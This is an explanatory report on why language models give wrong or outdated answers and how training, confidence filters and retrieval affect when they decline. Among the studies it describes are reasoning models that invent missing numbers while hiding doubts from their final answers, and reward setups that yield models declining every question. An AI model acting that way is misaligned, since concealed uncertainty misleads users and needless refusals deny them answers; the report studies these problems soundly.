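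Elbadry and colleagues say existing methods cannot detect such changes, but they scored those methods on whether a fact had changed, not on whether the answer was wrong. A model can also be wrong about a fact that has not changed. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers to unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. Entropy therefore gives some warning of outdated answers, though less than of invented ones.

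The researchers also trained probes specifically to detect changed facts, which reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts absent from the probes' training data. A model can't have learned that a coach lost his job after its training cutoff, so the probes may instead pick up signs that a fact was likely to change, such as a post with frequent turnover or a term that was about to end.

To check that the probes were measuring each model's own knowledge, the researchers gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their two cutoffs. The older model's probe almost always gave the higher score. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the probes weren't responding only to the wording. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have learned to respond differently to the same year in a question.

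### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal methods offer a mathematical guarantee without requiring the confidence scores to be calibrated. In one version, a developer collects n questions with known answers and finds a threshold at which

(wrong answers released + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

Suppose the limit is 8% and there are 999 calibration questions. The threshold may then release at most 79 wrong answers to those questions. This guarantees that the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is at most 8%, averaged over possible sets of calibration questions.

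The proof assumes that any of the 1,000 questions, including the new one, was equally likely to be the new one. This assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, holds if all the questions are drawn independently from the same mix. The formula adds one to the number of wrong answers to allow for the worst case, in which the system gets the new question wrong.

The imperfect filter from the earlier example releases wrong answers to 7.2% of questions on the 80/20 mix, which is within the 8% limit. On the 50/50 mix, it releases wrong answers to 11.25% of questions, which is over the limit. The proof no longer applies on the 50/50 mix because a new question is more likely to concern a poorly covered fact than the calibration questions were.

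Even on the original mix of questions, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. The filter releases wrong answers to 4.5% of questions about well-covered facts and 18% of those about poorly covered ones. A person who asks mostly about obscure subjects therefore faces a much higher risk of error than the guaranteed average. The 8% is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer.

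A developer who can estimate how common each kind of question has become can reweight the calibration questions to match, as long as the calibration set includes some examples of each kind. Reweighting can't help when the correct answer has changed, because the calibration set still lists the old one as correct.

### Can a system learn to recognise unfamiliar questions?

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar questions directly and decline them or treat them differently. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible for a classifier that trains only on familiar examples. The classifier must put familiar inputs into their correct categories and flag the rest. They call the task learnable if some training method satisfies:

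average error − lowest error possible with the available rules ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Researchers have proved that no method can learn from familiar examples alone to flag unfamiliar inputs for every possible combination of the two. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, "Which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics?" is worded the same before and after a new Games. Whether a system should flag the question depends on what has happened since training, and the familiar examples don't contain that information.

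Even when overlap is ruled out, the standard fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues studied can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Other conditions can also make the task learnable, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

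*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of these impossibility results depend on how strictly learnability is defined. Several become positive results under a weaker definition, which doesn't require the same amount of data to be enough in every case.

Both papers are about classifiers with a fixed set of categories, so their theorems don't directly give an error rate for a chatbot. The overlap problem still applies to changed facts, because a detector given only the question can't determine whether the answer has changed.

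## Can models be trained to say they do not know, and does it carry over to new material?

A confidence filter leaves the model unchanged and screens its answers before showing them. Developers can also train the model itself to decline. But a model can learn to decline without learning to recognise what it doesn't know. It may learn only what the unanswerable questions in its training looked like, and then it will make mistakes when users ask questions that look different.

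### What fine-tuning examples teach

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer questions, using 10,000 questions with correct answers, and the model did not learn the facts behind 2,000 of them in pretraining. Those 2,000 examples also train the model to state specific facts it had no basis for.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Before fine-tuning, they asked a Google model each question several times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known beforehand. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase in errors, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts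 but few of the unknown ones.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that a model facing an unfamiliar question tends to copy the kind of reply it saw with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those examples contained specific answers, it gives one. If the developer replaced those answers with "I don't know", it tends to say that instead. On this account, models invent answers partly because fine-tuning teaches them to, and developers can train them to say they don't know instead.

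A method called R-Tuning uses a model's mistakes to teach it when to express uncertainty. The developer first asks the model every training question and compares its answers with the correct ones. If the model was right, the developer keeps the answer in the training example and adds a statement of certainty. If it was wrong, the developer changes the example to express uncertainty. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the relabelled examples.

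*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes these examples as marking the model's "apparent" knowledge boundary. The boundary is only apparent because a lucky guess is labeled certain, while a fact the model could have recalled with different wording is labeled uncertain. The labels also fit only the model that was tested, since a larger model trained on them would learn to express uncertainty about facts it can recall. They are also accurate only as of the answer key's date. If the key says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, the method trains the model to be certain of an outdated answer.

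### What ordinary post-training does

Most post-training has other aims, such as making a model helpful or good at maths, but it still affects how often the model declines. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, the owner of a dog prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

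The unanswerable questions in this test include those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the user wants. They also include questions the researchers call stale, whose answers changed after the model's cutoff. A reply counts as an abstention if it asks for clarification or adds a caveat about the uncertainty, so the model doesn't have to refuse outright. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A small language model judged the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled.

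Abstention rates ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. On questions where the models' information was out of date, more accurate models tended to abstain less, perhaps because a model that has learned more facts also has more outdated answers to give.

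To find out which stage of training was responsible, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. Fine-tuning on example replies, followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies, increased abstention on most kinds of question. But fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, which the researchers suspect were rare in the training data. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths problems and other tasks with automatically checked results, reduced abstention overall.

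Reasoning models showed the same effect more strongly. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths problems, where they were otherwise better. When a problem lacked a necessary number, they often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems but didn't make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

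The likely reason is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Training that rewards only correct results gives a model no reward for pointing out that a problem can't be solved. If so, the cause is the reward, not reasoning itself. Results from GPT-5 support this. OpenAI rewarded it for admitting that a task was impossible, and it described charts that were missing far less often than o3 did.

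The newest models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025, and later ones vary widely. On Artificial Analysis' test of specialist facts, when Gemini 4 Argon didn't know the right answer, it rarely gave a wrong one, while Claude Fable 5.1 usually did. Leading developers can thus make a model very cautious on such questions, but not all have done so. The test has no questions with false premises or missing details, so it can't show whether later models still have the other weaknesses that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

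### Rewarding a model for declining

A developer can give separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, here R, D and W. Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, these rewards set a confidence threshold. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns more on average than declining when:

p > (D − W) ÷ (R − W)

TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, give 0.1 for declining and nothing for an error. The table compares these rewards with ordinary scoring and with the strictest training setting in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

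| Reward scheme | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 90% |

The model never has to state its chance of being right during this training. In the common version, it writes several replies to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. Suppose it writes four replies under Wang and colleagues' scheme. If three give wrong names and one declines, the average reward is 0.025, and the refusal becomes more probable because its reward is above that. If one reply is right, two are wrong and one declines, the average rises to 0.275, so the right answer becomes more probable and the other three replies, including the refusal,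 become less probable. Over many questions, the model should learn to decline those it rarely answers correctly.

The method can't reinforce declining if the model never declines. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a related problem that arises when all the sampled replies are answers. A larger penalty for answering then lowers every reward and the average by the same amount. The differences between them stay the same, so the model doesn't learn that errors are now penalized more heavily.

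Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B (4 billion). The short training questions came from the TriviaQA quiz collection and from maths problems, a quarter of which had no solution. They did not train the models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. The table shows results for the version of the training that scored only final answers. The last column is calculated from the others.

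| Model and test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 37% → 43% | 62% → 27% | 63% → 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 34% → 41% | 66% → 19% | 66% → 31% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 1.9% | 51% → 12% | 96% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 0.7% | 71% → 5% | 96% → 88% |

The training sharply reduced errors, including on the unfamiliar test. MiMo-7B gave about three-quarters fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA and just as many right ones, so it wasn't declining questions at random. But both models had learned so little about these subjects that nearly nine in ten of their remaining answers were wrong. Users would have almost as much reason to doubt an answer as before the training.

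Both models also became much better at declining questions designed to be unanswerable. On a set called Self-Aware, for example, Qwen3-4B went from declining 54% to 93%. But the researchers scored only the unanswerable questions in that set, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

MiMo-7B learned to say it did not know before it learned to answer more questions correctly. Learning one reply that fits many questions is easier than learning many separate facts. The model's error rate on TriviaQA fell quickly during roughly the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose clearly only after the error rate had levelled off.

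### Learning to decline from a passage

A model that learns to decline unanswerable questions like those it was trained on may not do so with other kinds of questions. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Silence Is Golden* by training Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on TimeQA, a dataset in which each question names a time and comes with a long passage. A question is unanswerable if the passage contains no correct answer for that time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, it should have replied "No Answer" but named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974.

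The researchers first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked examples from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning. On the easier half of TimeQA, the model matched the reference answer exactly 43% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o given the same passages. That score doesn't show how poorly the model judged when to decline. It declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions but also 228 answerable ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals were mistakes.

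Only 12% of the training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised this to 50%, the model declined every test question. The reward scheme explains why. Apart from small bonuses for format and partial matches, a right answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and any error earned nothing. With an even mix, a model that always declines earns an average of half a point per question, and a model that always answers earns more only if it gets over half of the answerable questions right. With the original mix, it needs to get only about 7% of them right to earn more than a model that always declines. The same rewards can therefore produce a model that answers when it should decline or one that declines everything, depending on how many unanswerable questions the developer includes.

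Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions about passages. About half of the 3,000 looked answerable but weren't. The table shows the share that each model declined to answer, before and after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 83% | 71% |
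| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 69% | 45% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.3% |
| 7B, before training | 13% | 1% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 69% | 22% |

After reinforcement learning, the small model almost never declined to answer questions on the new material. For example, one question was which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. The model answered "Netherlands", although the passage mentions only that the symbol is often used there.

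Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to transfer to other domains, but their fine-tuning figures are more encouraging. Training widened the gap between the 7B model's refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions from 11 to 47 percentage points, so the model became much better at telling them apart. The 1.5B model also improved, even though it declined fewer unanswerable questions, because it stopped declining so many answerable ones.

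The improvement was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option, and the fine-tuned 7B model declined to answer 42 of about 240, up from 17. SQuAD 2.0 and TimeQA both give the model a passage to search for the answer, whereas on MMLU it has to know enough about the subject to reject every remaining option. Training a model to notice that a passage lacks an answer may therefore do little to help it notice gaps in its own knowledge.

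### When the model loses permission to decline

Training prompts often tell the model what to do if it doesn't know the answer. Wang and colleagues checked whether a model would still decline to answer without that instruction. During training, half of the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction in any prompt, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

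This result is striking, but the report of it is short and doesn't say which of the two models was used. One possible explanation is that refusals rarely earned a reward in the half without the instruction, so the model could have learned to decline only when the prompt allowed it. If so, it may have recognized that it didn't know the answer but followed the prompt. Whatever the explanation, a user who asked a question without that instruction would get an invented answer.

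The researchers recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models do so more often, without many more needless refusals. This is an easy remedy for a chatbot, since the user doesn't have to remember it. Because the prompt affects how often a model abstains, a test whose prompt permits "I don't know" can't show how the model behaves in a product whose prompt doesn't. Pęzik and colleagues permitted that answer in their tests on recent news, where some commercial models declined nearly every question about events after their cutoff.

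### Declining facts the model might not know

In the TimeQA study, the passage determines whether a question can be answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* is closer to the problem of rare facts. All its questions have a correct answer, and the model receives no passage. The model should decline only when its own answer would be wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. They compared reinforcement learning with a learned selector. The selector is a separately trained copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained the selector to predict the labels. The model that writes the answers stays the same, and the system shows an answer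 only if the selector's estimate is above the required confidence.

They tested everything on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, which is drawn from Google searches. The table gives averages for required confidences of 65% and 85%. The simple filter uses the original model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be true, adjusted using separate TriviaQA questions.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
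|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
| Original model with simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 10% | 43% |

On TriviaQA, the system answered more questions and made fewer errors with the selector than with the simple filter. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter setting, where the simple filter let through only 2 answers to 2,000 questions. At the 65% setting, the system answered about the same number of questions with either method, but its error rate was 16% with the selector and 23% with the simple filter.

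The results on NQ-Open were much worse. When the required confidence is 65%, a system should get at most 35% of its answers wrong, but the selector got 46% wrong. At 85%, the limit is 15%, but it got 34% wrong. Its average score was therefore slightly lower than the zero it would get by declining every question.

Some of what the selector had learned still applied to the new questions. On NQ-Open, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original model's estimate. The selector's probabilities were too high, partly because the researchers had adjusted them on TriviaQA. Other calibrators have the same problem when the mix of questions changes.

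The negative score is also uncertain. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match an accepted wording. A reviewer who checked 150 replies from both tests, with help from ChatGPT, found that 40 of the replies marked wrong were right. Correcting these moved the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, and the margin of error then included zero. So the selector may be slightly better or slightly worse than a system that never answers, but either way it wouldn't be useful for those questions.

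Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious on both tests, so the habit of declining carried over. But it answered few questions on NQ-Open, and almost half of those answers were still wrong. It also barely responded to the confidence level that the prompt required. Raising that level from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only about 2 percentage points. A version trained with the same penalty for every confidence level responded just as much. The models seem to have learned to be more cautious in general rather than to compare their chance of being right with the required level.

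The researchers tried four variations of the training, each with three random starting points, and found no consistent advantage for any of them. They used only 504 training questions per run and don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach models to say they don't know. TruthRL reported better results with a different reward, different data and a language model to check the answers.

### Training on events that never happened

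News is difficult to use in these experiments because a test about recent events soon ends up in the training data of newer models. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoided this by using language models and human checkers to invent storms, elections, a football World Cup and other events for the years 2030 to 2035. They checked that the details were consistent, for example that a typhoon's wind speed matched the damage.

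They then taught some of these events to three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models first read invented news articles, then trained on pairs of replies. This second step made the better reply in each pair more probable than the worse one. For a fact in the articles, the better reply was a correct answer, and the worse one was an invented answer or a needless refusal. For an event the articles never mentioned, or an extremely specific detail of an event they did mention, the better reply declined to answer and the worse one invented an answer. The pairs that favored declining made up a fifth of the final training mix, and general examples from Tülu 3 made up half.

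To test whether the models would decline new questions, the researchers wrote 258 questions about events and details that never appeared in training. Some concerned other events from 2030 to 2035, some concerned later events, and others asked for details such as the exact temperature during a hurricane that the model had learned about. The right response was always to decline. The table shows how often each model did so, with 542 invented facts added.

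| Model | Before training | Trained on event data only | Event data plus general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

After the full training, Llama declined about six more times out of 258. Gemma's gain is clearer, but Olmo declined considerably less often than before. The method therefore did more to preserve Llama's and Gemma's existing ability to decline than to create a new one, and it didn't preserve Olmo's.

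The middle column relates to Gekhman and colleagues' warning about new facts. Training on the event data alone made Llama and Olmo less likely to decline to answer, even though that data included many examples of declining. Llama's accuracy on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects also fell from 33% to 27%, and general examples brought it back up to 31%. Teaching a model the news can therefore damage its older knowledge and make it less likely to decline, but other training data can repair some of the damage. Methods that edit individual facts directly in the weights did far worse, with Llama declining only about 5% of the unanswerable questions when averaged across four such methods.

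The experiment also makes it harder for a model to rely on dates. An ordinary model can decline any question about 2034 because the year is in the future. After this training, Llama correctly answered 74% of questions about the events it had learned. Many of the questions it was supposed to decline were about the same years, so it couldn't have done well on both sets by looking at the year alone. But the 258 questions also include events after 2035, where the year is enough, and requests for implausibly precise details, which a model might learn to recognise by their form. The overall score doesn't separate out the untaught events from 2030 to 2035, where good results would be the best evidence that Llama had noticed a gap in what it knew.

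### A missing fact or a familiar cue

High refusal rates on recent news are progress for users, even if the refusals depend only on a date in the question. A model whose data ends in 2025 is right to decline a question about an election in June 2026, and the date alone is enough reason. But a model that relies on recent dates can fail to decline other questions it can't answer. Kazei's small Qwen model, for example, declined some questions that named a recent year but none of the obscure questions about the past.

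A model trained to decline when one kind of information is missing can still answer when another kind is missing. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with black images, it learned to decline only when shown those images. Wang and colleagues' model may have used the prompt that permits "I don't know" as a cue. In each case, the model could fit the training examples with an easier rule than checking for the missing information, so training did not require it to learn to check.

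Questions about facts that change, such as the latest Olympic host, give no obvious sign that the model's answer may be out of date. R-Tuning would teach a model to doubt its answer only if the answer key was newer than most of the model's knowledge. Training could still teach the model that some kinds of fact, such as who holds an office, go out of date. The model could then include the date its answer applies to.

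There is also evidence that training can teach models more than cues. After training, MiMo-7B gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA without losing right ones, even though the questions it could answer looked much like those it couldn't. The learned selector also ranked answers better on a dataset it wasn't trained on. These improvements are smaller and less reliable than the refusal rates that a date can produce, but they require the model to distinguish facts it has learned from similar ones it hasn't, which is harder.

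Zheng and colleagues' invented events could provide a stricter test. Researchers could teach half of the events to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, then ask both copies the same questions about all the events, so that dates, wording and level of detail would not differ between them. A copy that had learned to recognise its own gaps would answer questions about the events it was taught and decline the rest, while one that relied on the form of the question would treat both halves alike.

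### What users lose

Training a model to decline questions usually also reduces the number it answers correctly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B's share of correct answers on SimpleQA fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may have been facts it had learned. The same training made it refuse about 30% of the requests in FActScore, which tests models on writing short biographies. The average number of factual claims per response, counting refusals, fell from about 17 to 5. A larger share of the claims was correct, 52% instead of 29%, but a reader who wanted a full biography would learn less.

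The model's score on a 2024 maths competition also fell from 62.5% to 55%, while MiMo-7B's rose from 49% to 67%. The researchers suspect their maths examples were worse than those Qwen's developers used. Developers who add abstention training therefore have to check skills that seem unrelated to it.

Even one example of an unanswerable question in the prompt can make a model too cautious. When Zhou and colleagues added one, their 1.5B model correctly declined more questions, but it also declined more that it could have answered.

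Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many of the questions people ask are unanswerable. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned 7B model declined far more unanswerable SQuAD questions than the original, but it also declined about a fifth of the answerable ones. Suppose it kept those rates on 1,000 user questions. If half were unanswerable, the training would prevent about 284 unsupported answers and cause about 106 needless refusals. If only 5% were unanswerable, it would prevent about 28 and cause about 200. In the second case, the training would be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer did at least seven times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is plausible for a question about a drug dose but not for most quiz questions.

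## Does web search or a supplied document solve the problem?

A search can find facts a model never learned, such as last night's news or the minutes of a village council. The system adds the text it finds to the model's context before the model answers. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The text can also come from a company's files or from the user. A search can't find a fact that only the user knows, but retrieval seems an obvious remedy for questions about new events, changed facts and rare facts.

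### Five steps that can each go wrong

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. Late that month, journalists asked assistants with web search "Who is the Pope?" for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one reply. These and other replies in the study show how errors can still arise at each step of retrieval.

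Some products search the web for every question, while others let the model decide whether to search. A model that has learned from thousands of pages that Francis is pope has no obvious reason to check whether he still is. Gemini named Francis without citing a source and suggested looking for articles about him, which is consistent with not having searched. ChatGPT also seems not to have searched when it denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured.

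The system then turns the question into a search query. If the model still treats 2024 as the current year, it may add "2024" to the query and get pages that support its outdated answer.

Next, the system selects passages from the results. A passage can match the question closely and still be old. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

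The fourth step is to judge whether the passages contain enough information. One of ChatGPT's two sources for its answer about Francis was the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. A system that detected that this article was irrelevant could search again or decline to answer.

Finally, the model has to use what it finds. Copilot retrieved the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, but still named him as the current pope.

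Small failure rates add up over these steps. Suppose a system gets 100 questions that need a search. It searches for 90, finds a passage with the answer for 72 of those, and reads the passage correctly for 65. Of the other 35 questions, it didn't search for 10, didn't find the right passage for 18 and misread the passage for 7. It can decline to answer the first 28 of these only if it detects that information is missing, which models without search often fail to do.

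### How much a document helps

To measure how much a document helps a model, researchers need one the model hasn't learned from. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had people write nearly 18,000 articles about invented people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University". Each article is about 1,000 words and comes with five questions.

They compared results on these articles with results on TriviaQA, where models have probably learned many of the answers. The table shows recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's reply.

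| Model | Invented articles: question only | Invented articles: with document | TriviaQA: question only | TriviaQA: with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 61% | 93% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17% | 56% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 55% | 61% | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 27% | 72% | 88% | 87% |

Supplying a document greatly improved scores when the facts were new to the model. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores without a document exclude unanswerable questions, while the scores with one may include them. On TriviaQA, the document raised the smallest model's score but lowered GPT-4o's, probably because the extra text was distracting. Searching for every question can therefore make some answers worse.

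Even with the documents, all the models that Monteiro and colleagues compared on both sets did worse on the invented articles than on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that models rely on memory more than on reading. But part of the gap may arise because many reference answers about the invented articles are full sentences, so a short correct reply can miss most of the reference answer's words. For example, "Depression and anxiety" would get low recall if the reference answer also repeated the doctor's name and the question.

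Some answers were also easy to guess. GPT-3.5 was asked what the Banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore and correctly suggested death without seeing the article, because the Banshee is part of real folklore. The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. Monteiro and colleagues planned to release the last articles in June 2025, so newer models may have learned from them.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

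About a fifth of the questions on the invented articles have no answer in the text. The question writers saw only an automatic summary, so they sometimes asked for details the article didn't include. In SQuAD 2.0, the test that Zhou and colleagues used, people deliberately wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in retrieval and defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply this test without knowing the right answer.

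Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the supplied text contained enough information to answer them. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the text was insufficient for 55% of questions. The researchers then tested several models from 2024 on Musique and two other sets. When the text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious than the others. The models also answered some questions wrongly when the text was sufficient, so better search alone wouldn't remove all the errors.

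With retrieved text added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 52% of questions, down from 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 19%, down from 100%. GPT-4o dropped only from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But Monteiro and colleagues found that every model they tested declined unanswerable questions more often when it had a document.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Joren and colleagues' rates cover all questions, including those the retrieved text answers, where a model should abstain less. Monteiro and colleagues counted only questions the model couldn't answer from the text it was given, and told it to reply "UNANSWERABLE" in such cases. A missing detail may also be easier to notice in a single article that plainly lacks it than in several related passages.

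Declining whenever the context is insufficient would be a simple remedy, but it would also lose correct answers. The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they already knew the answer, and sometimes the text supplied a missing link or the question had only two possible answers. If 55 of 100 questions had insufficient context and the model got 35% of them right, this rule would lose about 19 correct answers.

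Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. When models answered the same share of questions, this raised the proportion of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though Gemma showed no gain on the Musique dataset. They also fine-tuned models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

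Commercial chatbots may also have become less cautious as they gained search. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tests chatbots with false claims from the news. According to the EBU, NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that search improved some answers but that chatbots became more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news. The companies also changed their models during that year, so search may not be the only cause.

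### When a document contradicts the model's memory

In its answer about the Pope, Copilot repeated outdated information despite newer evidence. Gemini made a similar mistake in May 2025 when it described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited contained the correct information. Both models had the text they needed, so another search would not necessarily have helped.

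Developers could train models to follow retrieved text whenever it conflicts with what they learned in training. This would fix the answer about the Pope, but it would also make a model accept propaganda on a new page. A model that always relied on its training would reject some of that propaganda, but it would get every fact that had since changed wrong. The right choice depends on the page's date, whether the fact could have changed since training, and whether the source is reliable.

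Dates are a particular problem when a story develops quickly. Yle's journalists found that assistants often combined articles from different times into one misleading account. An earthquake's death toll may rise for weeks, so articles can give different figures that were all correct when published. Journalists found significant problems, other than with sourcing, in 47% of replies about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

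### Three tests of chatbots on the news

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists assessed 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant issue in 45%.

This figure includes problems other than false facts. Sourcing problems, such as links that didn't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of replies. Significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20%. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems, but each of the four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its replies.

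The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since assistants use their articles and may draw readers away. They also asked each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. But the questions came from real searches, and the organisers didn't choose them to provoke mistakes. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of replies had significant issues, down from 51% in its earlier test, and 25% had accuracy problems, down from 31%.

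The British fact-checking charity Full Fact used harder material. From February 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, just before it published its articles and again afterwards. In the first five months it identified 39 major errors, 33 of them in answers given before publication. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

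The 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked and some of the errors involve several models. About four-fifths concern images or videos. Identifying a video of a fire is a different task from finding a fact in a news article, especially when the prompt contains only a link to a social media post. OpenAI objected to the use of these links and pointed out that Full Fact had used the developer API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, though one of them was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

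Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that it consistently debunked them. But Google ran these tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were probably already online and may have helped Gemini answer correctly. In Full Fact's own second round, after publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. Other errors remained, and Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but wrongly said he was not mayor of New York.

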